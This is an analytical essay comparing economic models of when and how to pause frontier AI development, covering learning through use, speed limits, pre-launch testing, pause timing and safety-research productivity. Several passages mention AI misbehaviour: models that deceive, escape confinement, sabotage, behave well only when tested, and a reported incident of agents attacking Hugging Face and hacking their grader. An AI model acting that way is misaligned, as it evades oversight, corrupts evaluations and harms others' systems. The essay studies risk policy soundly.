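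Society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period, but it learns whether to continue. Full adoption is worthwhile up to a probability of about 39 percent. So even a pessimist who would never use AI if there were nothing to learn may want to adopt it quickly.

Gans uses the term "lab learning" for Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people can discover harm without adopting the technology. In the example, waiting would be worth 0.63 if a laboratory caught every harm, making it the better policy. If the laboratory caught only half of all harms, waiting would be worth about 0.23, less than full adoption. Delay becomes the better policy only when the laboratory catches about three quarters of them. The two models therefore differ over how much people can find out without using the technology.

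If society cannot undo adoption, whether the chance to learn should make it adopt more or less at first depends on how worried it is at the start. At a 20 percent probability of harm, society would adopt AI fully if there were nothing to learn, but with learning it should start with only about 69 percent of the economy, so that the rest can stay out if a harm appears. At 27 percent, it would stay out altogether without learning, but with learning it should adopt AI in about 45 percent of the economy. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the summary in Economic Policy, says that learning from real-world use turns the precautionary argument "on its head". That is true when society can withdraw the technology, but when it cannot, optimists should still go more slowly than they would without learning.

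Each assumption suits some harms better than others. Gans thinks laboratory learning works for drugs and building codes, because people can test the product under conditions similar to those in which it will be used. It works less well when harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change behaviour only once millions use it.

Learning through use is much less attractive if the harm is a catastrophe in the sense of the earlier models. Gans mostly has in mind job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which would leave people alive to change course. If full use revealed the danger by killing everyone, nobody would be left to use the knowledge. Use could still help if weaker systems or smaller deployments showed what stronger or larger ones would do. But those lessons may not last, and Li Gan allows for safety knowledge that loses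 value as capability advances.

Limited trials are a possible compromise. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator decide whether an algorithm can be released to the public immediately or must go through a restricted trial. The regulator would then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the algorithm. They find that taxing developers for expected harm would work less well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each one believes.

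### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A regulator may not know which kind of learning matters more, and a firm may know things that the regulator does not. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both. In its model, a technology is either good or bad, and a firm decides how far to scale it up in each period but can never scale it back. Information arrives as the scale increases and as time passes. Scale and time can interact, for example when a side effect appears only after a large rollout and several years of use. The firm is more willing to gamble than society because it bears too little of the harm or receives too much of the gain.

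They recommend an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if it were in control and had only the public evidence. That becomes the firm's upper limit, and below it the firm can do as it likes, without taxes or subsidies. For example, a regulator might set a limit of 10 units this year and plan to raise it to 20 next year, but leave it at 10 if a warning appears. The limit cannot fall, because nobody can undo the scale already reached.

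Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. The guarantee covers uncertainty about the firm, in particular what it learns and how eager it is to gamble. Each rule is judged by how well it performs when the firm has whatever information and preferences are worst for that rule. The regulator still weighs the technology's good and bad possibilities by their probabilities and maximises expected welfare, rather than assuming the worst about the technology.

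The proof has two parts. First, no rule can guarantee more than the regulator would achieve by controlling the technology directly, because the firm might know nothing the regulator doesn't. Second, the speed limit never delivers less than that, because the firm can depart from the regulator's path only by going more slowly. A firm that likes to gamble slows down only if it has seen bad news or wants to keep the option of stopping. Society is more cautious than the firm, so on average it benefits from the slowdown too.

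Of the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later, provided the technology has a finite number of possible levels. Some other rules set the same limit but pay the firm more as it approaches that limit. Those payments discourage the firm from stopping early, so the regulator would later do better to remove them. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that their results still hold if safety research can turn a bad technology into a good one over time.

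The guarantee does not determine how fast to go. To calculate the limit, the regulator has to judge how much public evidence will come from use and how much from waiting, and Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman on this point. If use is the main source of evidence and the prospects look good, the limit may be high from the start. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI training premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. Their model has only one firm, so it does not show what happens if the limit applies to one developer but not its rivals.

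### Testing before the launch

Bostrom adds learning to his model of a single launch by letting developers test the system first. The launch risk starts at 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, each equally likely, so the average is 50 percent. Safety research lowers all seven possible levels by the same proportion, and works fastest just after the technology becomes ready. Each time research has cut the risk by another 20 percent, developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

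By the first test, each of the seven risk levels has fallen by a fifth, and their average is 40 percent. A system whose risk started at 1 percent has a 99.2 percent chance of passing, and one that started at 99 percent has about a 21 percent chance. Bayes' rule reweights each level by how likely it made the result, so a pass lowers the expected launch risk from 40 to about 24 percent and a failure raises it to about 64 percent.

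The right time to launch depends on test results that nobody has yet, so Bostrom looks for the best policy instead of a single best date. A policy is a rule for whether to launch or wait, given each combination of date and test results. He works out the best policy backwards from the last date, comparing the value of launching with the value of waiting for more research and perhaps another test.

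If the technology is ready today and research later slows to removing 5 percent of the risk a year, the best fixed date without tests is 3.9 years away. With tests, the average delay is 1.4 years if the true starting risk is 1 percent, 4.9 years if it is 50 percent, and 8.9 years if it is 99 percent. No fixed date could separate these cases. Bostrom compares the two approaches in eight scenarios, with delay counted from the moment the technology is ready:

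| Years until ready | Yearly fall in risk at the ordinary pace | Average delay without tests | With tests | Average launch risk without tests | With tests | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3.90 years | 5.05 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.58% |
| 0 | 10% | 6.30 years | 4.23 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 2.95% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.30 years | 3.23 years | 20.2% | 17.3% | 1.31% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.50 years | 3.03 years | 15.1% | 11.5% | 1.71% |
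| 10 | 5% | 1.30 years | 2.05 years | 15.7% | 14.8% | 0.37% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.30 years | 1.09 years | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.45% |
| 20 | 5% | 1.30 years | 0.93 years | 9.4% | 9.6% | 0.28% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.30 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.06% |

Testing raises expected utility in every scenario, but it lengthens the average delay in only four of them. In the second scenario, the best plan without tests is to wait 6.3 years in case the system is one of the dangerous ones. Tests let developers launch the safer systems sooner, which cuts the average delay by about two years but slightly raises the average risk.

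The gains are small partly because the tests are weak and infrequent. In the first scenario, they take place after about 2 months, 7 months, 1.7 years and 6 years. Each test barely distinguishes a launch risk of 10 percent from one of 20 percent, since a system with the lower risk passes 90 percent of the time and one with the higher risk passes 80 percent of the time. Bostrom adds that real tests could show researchers what to work on, which the model leaves out.

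The model assumes that more dangerous systems fail tests more often. If a dangerous system could pass as reliably as a safe one, developers would learn nothing from a pass. The tests are also useless to a company or government that has already committed to a launch date, because in the model testing helps only if it leads to some systems being launched sooner and others later.

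## Whether a pause is worth more early or late

Developers could pause before they build a powerful AI system, partway through building it, or after finishing it but before deploying it. Bostrom recommends the last option. In Gan's main scenario, the best time is the first day of the takeoff period. Both assume that researchers spend the pause making AI safer, but they disagree about when that research achieves the most and how dangerous the pause itself is.

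### Pausing once the system exists

Bostrom's multiphase model drops the assumption that safety research removes the same fraction of the launch risk every year. Phase 1 is the time until a full AGI system is technically ready to deploy. Researchers have to work on weaker systems and on theory, without knowing which algorithms the final system will use, so he expects moderate progress. Phase 2 begins when the system is ready and lasts until its developers deploy it. It has four parts:

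- **Phase 2a** lasts weeks or months. Researchers can probe the real system under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work, so progress is very rapid.
- **Phase 2b** lasts about a year. Progress is still fast, although the easiest problems are gone.
- **Phase 2c** lasts several years. Progress falls back to roughly the pace of phase 1, because the remaining problems are hard enough to cancel the advantage of having the system.
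- **Phase 2d** has no end. Progress is very slow and depends on fundamental research or new kinds of AI.

The best pause tends to end when research starts removing risk more slowly. For example, research might remove 70 percent of the risk a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for the next five years, and 2 percent a year after that. For the life expectancy of existing people, the earlier formula then gives thresholds of 2, 8, 32 and 54 percent for the four successive parts of phase 2. Developers should wait while the launch risk is above the current threshold.

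| Launch risk when the system is ready | After 0.3 years | After 1.3 years | After 6.3 years | Best pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 3.6 months |
| 20% | 14% | 10% | 8% | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 35% | 26% | 20% | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 56% | 42% | 32% | 6.3 years |

Bostrom's fuller model gave these same pauses earlier for a technology that is ready today. Across his scenarios, the best pause is often months or a few years. In the third row, developers launch at a risk of 26 percent. That is still very high, but research has become so slow that more people would die during a longer wait than the wait would save.

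The same reasoning can justify hurrying through phase 1. For example, a system might take ten years to finish. If it could be launched today, the risk would be 50 percent, and research cuts that risk by 5 percent a year until the system is ready. The risk is then 30 percent, and a pause of 1.3 years lowers it to 16 percent, which gives an expected remaining life of about 900 years. If developers could instead have the system ready today and then pause for 1.3 years, the launch risk would be 26 percent, but expected remaining life would be about 1,000 years. The launch is riskier under the faster plan, but the plan avoids the deaths of the 22 percent of people who would die during a ten-year phase 1.

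Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Only the first half depends on counting the lives of existing people. If the aim is long-run survival and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the slower plan gives an 83 percent chance of survival and the faster one 74 percent. A pause in phase 2 raises the chance of survival in either case.

The advice also relies on developers pausing when the system is ready. One reader of Bostrom's forum post compared the strategy to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. Bostrom thinks company leaders or governments may have more control over this pause than over the length of phase 1, which depends on technical difficulty and competition. But he notes that the leading developer is currently only a few months ahead, which is less than most of the pauses in the table.

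Bostrom also warns that people may decide a premature pause was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. Another reader of Bostrom's post replied that this might have been true of a pause in 2023 but was unlikely to be true of one in 2026.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from a group that forecasts AI progress, also favours slowing down late. It argues that haste is most dangerous near the end, when AI is improving fastest, and that AI systems could by then be capable enough to do useful safety research. It therefore criticises rules that limit capability research to a fixed share of computing power, because most of the extra time would come while AI was still relatively weak. However, it says more time at lower capability levels may be better if rivals can easily steal or copy a company's models.

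### A model of the takeoff period

Gan takes his main numbers from the AI Futures Project but reaches the opposite conclusion about timing. At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under a safety-case regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits it, the probability falls to 40 percent. The AI Futures Project offered these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about them. Gan likewise describes them as judgments rather than estimates. He cites much lower figures from others, including medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers.

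The model follows one leading laboratory, whose capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. The laboratory's safety knowledge, S, multiplies both state hazard and step hazard by e^(-S), as in the earlier expression.

The laboratory gives 45 percent of its computing power to customers, 50 percent to capability research, and 5 percent to safety research. Progress accelerates because better models do faster research. At full speed, the laboratory needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability range and only 3 more to cover the second. Gan assumes that three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in that second half.

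Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard, so Gan works backwards from the 40 percent. He treats the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause starting on the first day, during which safety research continues at its usual rate and computing power stops growing. He calculates that for this pause to cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, S must grow by 0.0861 a month, so each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

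This step favours an early pause. The AI Futures Project prefers safety cases partly because they would slow companies down when the danger is high, which is mostly late in the takeoff period. Gan credits a pause on the first day with the same benefit. He acknowledges that this is a modelling assumption. If early research is less productive than the assumption implies, pausing early gains less.

### What one more month is worth

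The value of a month follows from comparing what a short pause adds to the hazard with what it removes. Three quantities are needed:

- A is the hazard still ahead, meaning the cumulative hazard from now to the end of the takeoff period if there is no pause.
- w is the hazard of standing still, which is the state hazard of the current model after allowing for safety knowledge. A pause adds no step hazard.
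- m is the safety knowledge gained in a month of pausing.

A pause that lasts a small fraction of a month, d, adds w × d to the cumulative hazard. It also adds m × d to safety knowledge, which multiplies every later hazard by e^(-md), or approximately 1 − md. The pause therefore removes about m × d × A from the hazard still ahead. Subtracting the added hazard and dividing by d gives the value of a month:

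v = m × A − w

The derivation assumes that after the pause the laboratory follows the same path, at the same pace, as it would have without one. But a laboratory whose computing power kept growing during the pause could go faster.

On the first day, A is 1.386, the cumulative hazard that corresponds to a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, and w is 0.0024. The value of a month is then

0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024 ≈ 0.117

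A long pause is worth less than this figure times its length, because each month of research leaves less hazard for the next month to remove. Twelve months count as about 7.5, so a year's pause lowers the cumulative hazard by 7.5 × 0.117, or about 0.875. The remaining hazard is 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan chose the productivity of research to produce this result, so it is a check on the arithmetic and not evidence that a pause would work.

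The value of a month falls throughout the takeoff period. Gan's formulas give these figures for the full-speed path:

| Month | Hazard still ahead (A) | Hazard removed by a month's research (m × A) | Hazard of standing still (w) | Value of a month (v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 1.344 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
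| 15.9 | 0.931 | 0.080 | 0.083 | −0.002 |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

At month 15.9, two thirds of the danger is still ahead, so there is plenty of risk left for research to reduce. A pause is not worthwhile at that point because the hazard of keeping the current model in use has grown to about 35 times its starting level, and now slightly exceeds what a month of research can remove.

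Learning more than four times as fast during the pause delays this date by less than two months. If the laboratory moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety, it learns 2.16 times as fast and a pause is worthwhile until month 16.7. If it gives all its computing power to customers, it learns half as fast and a pause is worthwhile until month 14.8.

The date is also the same for optimists and pessimists about AI. Dividing every hazard in the model by ten divides both A and w by ten, so v changes sign at the same moment. Someone who puts the full-speed risk at 5 percent can therefore agree on when to pause with someone who puts it at 75 percent, even if they disagree about how much the pause is worth.

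Two of the model's assumptions count heavily against a late pause. The first is that the current system stays in use while the laboratory waits, whereas Bostrom imagines researchers studying a finished system that nobody has deployed. If keeping the system out of use cut the hazard during a pause to a tenth of its assumed level, pausing would be worthwhile until about month 17.5. A month's pause would still be worth more early than late, because the hazard that research can remove keeps shrinking.

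Second, Gan counts no danger after month 18, so knowledge gained near the end can prevent little of the danger he counts. He tests this with a rule the AI Futures Project suggested that would let companies use only older models for AI research and would slow progress most near the end. When set to delay progress by up to a year, the rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 7 percentage points in the main scenario, and by about 30 if the final model remains dangerous after the takeoff period.

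### When to begin a year's pause

A month's pause is worth more late than early only if safety research becomes more productive as AI improves. With the figures in the table, a month's pause at month 15 is worth as much as one on the first day if research is about 1.9 times as productive by then. At month 17, research would have to be more than 5 times as productive, or about twice as productive if the laboratory could contain the model perfectly.

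Early research may also lose its value. A method for detecting deception in one model may not work on a stronger model with a different design. Gan therefore compares start dates for a 12-month pause under four sets of assumptions, with the laboratory moving its capability researchers' computing power to safety during the pause. At full speed the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent in every row:

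| Productivity of research at the end of the takeoff period | Knowledge kept from start to end | Best start | Probability of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | If it starts at the best date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

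If knowledge keeps its value, it is best to start the pause at once, even if research later becomes three times as productive. A year of concentrated research starting on the first day already removes about 89 percent of later hazard. Better research could remove only some of the remaining 11 percent, and waiting for it leaves the early months less protected. A very short pause removes much less of the hazard, so tripled productivity does favour waiting. The value of a month would then be about 0.25 on the first day and 0.28 at month 12.

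If half of early knowledge is lost but research does not become more productive, the best start moves to month 2.1, and waiting gains only 0.03 percentage points. If research also becomes more productive, the best start moves to month 9.2. By then, capability has covered about 18 percent of its range, research is 22 percent more productive than on the first day, and its results lose less value before the final models arrive. At any later stage, a month of research done at month 9.2 therefore gives about 39 percent more protection than a month done at the start.

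Even this pause comes long before the one Bostrom recommends. At month 9.2 of the full-speed path, about 94 percent of the danger is still ahead, and the final system is almost nine months away. Gan's fourth row supports waiting for somewhat better models, but not waiting until the final system is finished.

A slower takeoff strengthens the case for waiting. If the takeoff lasts 36 months, losing half of early knowledge alone moves the best start to month 21.3, although the gain is only about one percentage point. With tripled productivity as well, the best start is month 26.1, and the probability of catastrophe is 25 percent, compared with 31 percent for pausing at once. Gan treats 36 months as a slow case because the median forecasts from the AI Futures Project's model range from 9 to 18 months.

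In these results, the timing of a pause matters less than whether knowledge lasts. Losing half of that knowledge raises the risk left after an immediate pause from 15 to about 30 percent. Choosing the best date for the pause in the 18-month scenario lowers that risk by at most 3 percentage points.

### What would decide between them

Gan concludes that researchers should measure how much safety research lowers the hazard and how well the resulting knowledge carries over to stronger models. The second measurement bears more directly on when to pause. Researchers could take a safety method developed on one generation of AI, apply it unchanged to the next, and measure how much of its effect remains.

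For example, a monitoring method might prevent 80 percent of attempted sabotage in tests of one model but only 55 percent in tests of its successor. In Gan's units, the method's contribution to S would then fall by half, from 1.61 to 0.80. His pessimistic case assumes a loss of that size over the whole takeoff period. If each new generation of models caused such a loss, the argument for a late pause would be much stronger than in his table. If methods kept working from one generation to the next, and a month of safety work achieved no more with newer models than with older ones, his results would favour pausing early.

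A late pause also requires a finished system that researchers can study safely. If strong models tried to escape or interfere with research during confined testing, the hazard during the pause would be high just when Bostrom expects the fastest progress. Tests can only approximate these quantities, because a capable model might behave well when it recognises a test, and frequent minor failures need not mean a high risk of catastrophe.

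A laboratory may have to choose before this evidence arrives. Suppose it must start a year's pause either on the first day or at month 9.2 of an 18-month takeoff. If early knowledge fades and research becomes three times as productive, starting on the first day raises the probability of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points compared with waiting. If knowledge lasts and productivity stays the same, waiting raises it by about 9 points, from 15 to 24 percent by Gan's formula. Waiting is therefore the better choice only if the laboratory is at least 74 percent confident that the first case is true. In the 36-month version, where the later date is month 26.1, the required confidence is about two thirds.

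## How productive safety research must be for delay to reduce risk

In comparing early and late pauses, Gan assumes that a month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. He derived that figure from another group's rough judgment, and the true figure could be much lower. If it is zero, delay exposes people to danger for longer without reducing later hazard.

### Slowing down when research achieves nothing

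If safety research gives no protection, the total step hazard in Gan's model is the same at any pace, so slowing down only adds state hazard.

His example is a set of compute floors, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research. The floors cut capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of the lab's computing power, which lengthens the takeoff period from 18 to 30 months. Cumulative state hazard rises by about a third, from 0.69 to 0.93. The probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, from 75 to about 80 percent.

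A slowdown does more harm if it falls late in the takeoff period, when each extra month is more dangerous. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule restricting AI research to older models (here, at least 21 months old) raises the probability of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points, because most of its delay comes near the end of that period. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, that rule lowers the probability by about 7 points, and the compute floors lower it by about 59.

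Moving computing power from customers to safety research is less of a gamble, because if the research fails, customers lose services but capability arrives on the same dates and the risk does not change.

### Why an early pause can help without any learning

A complete stop at the beginning of the takeoff period lowers the probability of catastrophe, whereas a steady slowdown raises it. Even if nobody learns anything, the probability falls by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70 percent, when the lab pauses for the first 12 months and then resumes with its usual share of computing power.

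Computing power keeps growing during the pause. In the scenario it doubles every six months, so the lab resumes with four times as much as it had. Because research speed rises with the square root of computing power, the lab crosses the first levels twice as fast as it would have without the pause and the last ones about 35 percent faster, and therefore finishes only 5.2 months late.

The first model has a state hazard of only 0.00235 a month, so waiting 12 months adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, while the faster crossing afterwards removes 0.201. The pause in effect moves time from dangerous levels to a fairly safe one, whereas the compute floors add time at every level.

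The benefit disappears if the lab pauses later, because it then has a more dangerous model during the pause. Gan finds that a 12-month pause adds as much hazard as it saves if it starts at month 12.8. A pause that starts at month 15 raises the probability of catastrophe by 7.7 percentage points. If every level had the same state hazard, even the earliest pause would add risk.

These results assume a fixed 75 percent risk at full speed. If Gan instead keeps the hazards of his main scenario and removes the safety research, the risk at full speed is 99.6 percent. Each rule then changes that risk by at most half a percentage point, in the same direction as before.

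### The overhang worry

Many people fear the acceleration that makes Gan's early pause safer. They worry about an overhang, which is computing power or methods that build up unused during a pause and allow faster progress afterwards. The AI Futures Project calls such computing power "dry tinder" and warns that it could produce a very fast takeoff when an international agreement breaks down. Bostrom thinks a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and Gan notes that Bostrom lists an overhang among the ways a pause could backfire.

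Both sides expect the lab to go faster after a pause, but they disagree about how speed affects step hazard. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's terms, step hazard varies as speed raised to the power ζ. Gan assumes that ζ is 1, so going faster does not increase total step hazard, but it would if ζ were 2.

With Gan's other assumptions and ζ = 2, a 12-month pause would raise the probability of catastrophe to about 78 percent instead of lowering it to 70. The faster crossing after the pause would add about 0.29 of step hazard, more than the 0.20 of state hazard that the pause avoids. The pause without learning lowers risk only if ζ is below about 1.6.

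The risk from overhang grows with the length of the pause. If computing power kept doubling every six months through a three-year pause, the lab would cross the final levels about three and a half times as fast as it would have without the pause. With no safety learning, the probability of catastrophe would be about 62 percent if ζ = 1 and about 95 percent if ζ = 2. The overhang worry therefore applies more to international agreements lasting years than to a domestic pause of months.

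A regulator who fears haste can limit how much of the accumulated computing power goes into capability research. After a 12-month pause, the lab needs only one eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to follow its original path a year late. The limit prevents the faster crossing, so it also removes the benefit that did not depend on learning. If research still achieved nothing, the pause would raise the probability of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points, a small increase to accept in exchange for avoiding the bad outcome at ζ = 2.

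When safety research does work, the limit has an advantage even if ζ is 1, because a lab that hurries after the pause has less time to learn. In Gan's scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 15 percent if the lab moves its research computing power to safety for a year and then keeps to its original pace. It is 20 percent if the lab takes a nearly identical pause, starting six weeks later, and then resumes at full speed.

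### How much learning makes a delay worthwhile

The value of a month can be turned round to give the productivity at which delay breaks even. Research must reduce later hazard at a monthly rate of at least w/A, the hazard of standing still divided by the hazard still ahead. If the lab keeps to its original pace after the pause, Gan's full-speed path gives these break-even points:

| Month in which the pause occurs | Later hazard a month of research must remove | Share of Gan's fitted productivity |
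|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17% | 2% |
| 6 | 0.39% | 4.5% |
| 12 | 1.4% | 17% |
| 15 | 4.8% | 57% |
| 17 | 24% | 320% |

The fitted productivity of safety research is the 8.3 percent a month that Gan assumes. Research one-fiftieth as productive would justify a short pause at the start, but at month 17 it would have to be more than three times as productive as Gan assumes. The case for an early pause therefore depends on a much weaker claim about safety research than the case for a late one, unless research improves a great deal in between or developers can contain the model while they study it.

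A steady slowdown requires more productive safety research than an early pause to reduce risk, because some of its extra time is spent at dangerous capability levels. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculates the effect of moving one percentage point of computing power from capability research to customers while the safety share stays at about 15 percent. At fitted productivity, this lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.0082, because knowledge has more time to grow before each level arrives. At a tenth of that productivity, it raises the hazard by 0.0035, because the longer exposure outweighs the extra knowledge. Slowing down starts to help at 16.3 percent of fitted productivity, when a month of research at the same safety share removes about 1.9 percent of later hazard.

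### What a regulator can promise

Showing that a delay lowers risk is easier than guaranteeing that risk stays below a stated limit. Gan considers a regulator who wants to guarantee both a risk ceiling and a development deadline. The ceiling caps the hazard rate throughout the takeoff period. The deadline limits how late each level of capability can arrive, so that a rival cannot overtake the lab.

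The ceiling in his scenario is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. At full speed, the hazard exceeds this ceiling from month 13.1 onward. The deadline is 12 months, which is how long the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Each halving of the hazard takes 0.69 units of safety knowledge, S, so the knowledge needed is

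ln(2.82/0.0492) ≈ 4.05

or about 5.8 halvings. Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share that safety research receives. Raising that share from 5 to 100 percent therefore makes learning only 0.5 + 0.5 × √20, or 2.74, times as fast. At fitted productivity, S then grows by 0.0861 × 2.74 ≈ 0.236 a month, and one halving takes 2.9 months. The 5.8 halvings take at least 17.2 months, whatever the lab does with the rest of its schedule.

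The lab has 30 months, made up of 18 for the full-speed takeoff and 12 of permitted delay. If research is less than 0.57 (17.2/30) times as productive as the fitted figure, the lab could not meet the ceiling even by spending all 30 months on safety research. A regulator who cannot rule out productivity that low therefore cannot guarantee that any policy will meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

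The figure of 0.57 is too generous, because a lab that puts all its computing power into safety never develops the final model. Gan therefore looks for a policy that would work in practice, and finds one in which the lab learns first and then repeats the full-speed development path:

1. For 12 months, all computing power goes to safety research and capability does not advance.
2. For the next 18 months, the lab follows the original path exactly a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research needs only one eighth of it and safety research gets the rest.

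This policy must also cover step hazard, which at full pace is as large as the state hazard of the final model. It therefore needs one more halving than the minimum, for a total S of 4.74. The lab can reach that total in 30 months if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted figure. For values between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan has neither a policy that works nor a proof that none exists.

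At 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. If research has the full fitted productivity, the probability is 2 percent. Customers receive no services until month 30, and over five years they lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have had. The loss is this small only because most of the five-year value comes in the later years, when computing power is far more abundant.

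Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would make it possible to keep the promise with less loss to customers. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted figure, the lab could learn for 7.5 months and then give customers 39 percent of its computing power during development. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of the value over five years, but still about half of the value over two years. This policy would use up the safety margin, raising the probability of catastrophe at the fitted productivity from 2 percent to 8 percent.

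The promise is much harder to keep if safety knowledge is lost as models advance. If half of it is lost over the takeoff period, learning first works only if research is at least 1.07 times as productive as the fitted figure. The promise is easier to keep if the estimated danger is lower and the ceiling stays the same. For someone who puts the full-speed risk at 5 percent, the final model's state hazard would be about twice the ceiling, and just over three months of all-out research would lower it to the ceiling.

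### When a ceiling backfires

A regulator could drop the deadline and let development take as long as it needs to stay under the ceiling. In Gan's simulations, a lab that slows down just enough to do so falls 25 months behind at half the fitted productivity and 52 months behind at a quarter of it.

The long delay can leave people in more danger than full speed. When Gan sets the full-speed risk at 75 percent in each case, the ceiling raises that risk by 6.6 percentage points if safety research is half as productive as the fitted value, and by 20.1 points if it is a quarter as productive. The monthly hazard is lower under the ceiling, but it lasts for so many more months that the total risk is higher. A constant hazard at the ceiling would add up to a 77 percent probability of catastrophe over just 30 months.

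When safety research is half as productive, the result depends on how Gan makes the comparison. If the underlying hazards stay the same and the weaker research raises the full-speed risk to 93.5 percent, the ceiling lowers that risk to 88.1 percent. The ceiling also delays development by nearly 33 months, so the deadline fails either way.

With fixed shares of computing power, the lab's dates are known in advance, and only the risk depends on how well safety research works. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, these compute floors still lower the probability of catastrophe by 15 percentage points, with exactly a year of delay. A regulator who is unsure about safety research but sure about the deadline therefore has a reason to prefer fixed shares to a ceiling.

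### More time or more computing power

Much of the benefit in these results comes from doing more safety research, which does not always require delay. In Gan's companion paper, raising the share of computing power used for safety from 5 to 14.8 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent without delaying any level of capability. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the takeoff period. For the same loss, the probability falls to 51.0 percent if the lab initially uses more than a third of its computing power for safety and gradually returns to 5 percent.

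At that cost, also letting the lab slow capability research lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point. Slowing down matters more once customers have already given up a lot. If they lose 69 percent of the value of their services during the takeoff period, the best rule without a slowdown leaves a 30 percent risk. The best rule with a slowdown leaves a 21 percent risk, with a delay of about three months, if customers can use the computing power that capability research releases at the end. If they cannot, it leaves a 14.5 percent risk, with a delay of about five months.

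Whether time or computing power is the better investment depends on where safety knowledge comes from. If researchers learn mostly by watching models already in use, extra chips add little, and slowing down gives researchers more time to learn. Gan finds that when nine tenths of learning needs no dedicated computing power, slowing capability research is the cheaper way to reduce risk, whether or not customers can use the computing power it frees.

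The more of its computing power a lab already devotes to capability research, the less delay results from cutting that share by a percentage point. When the share is above 64 percent, cutting it is a smaller sacrifice than taking computing power from customers. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests that slowing research would be the smaller sacrifice there. But that figure includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64 percent.

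The productivity of safety research affects how much risk remains, but uncertainty about it has little effect on how the lab should divide its computing power. Gan compares fixed divisions across 13 versions of the safety technology, ten of which have no spillover from safety work to capability. In those ten, at the 11.5 percent cost, a regulator who has to choose a division in advance does at most 0.15 points worse than one who knows which version is true.

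Spillovers cause a larger loss, of up to 5.9 points. If safety work also makes models more capable, the same division of computing power leads to faster development. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and doubts that a regulator could separate them. It proposes that companies publish the code and results of their safety research, so that any company using the safety share for capability work would be helping its competitors. The required share would start at about 5 percent and rise towards 25 percent only if the research improved safety without adding too much capability.

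### What anyone has measured

As Gan says, no one has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard, so the bounds of 0.57 and 0.69 are fractions of an estimate based on judgment. In absolute terms, they correspond to research that removes about 4.8 and 5.8 percent of later hazard a month at the lab's usual level of effort.

The strongest claims about recent progress are also judgments. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He says current models offer an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how alignment succeeds and fails, and he believes one or two extra years of work could greatly reduce the risk.

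This is a reason to think research is more productive than it was three years ago, but it does not show how productive it is now. Research could be many times more informative than in 2023 and still remove less than 1 percent of later hazard each month. As evidence for urgency, Amodei cites a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hack the system that graded them. This evidence is mixed, because researchers can learn from such a failure but existing safety methods did not prevent it.

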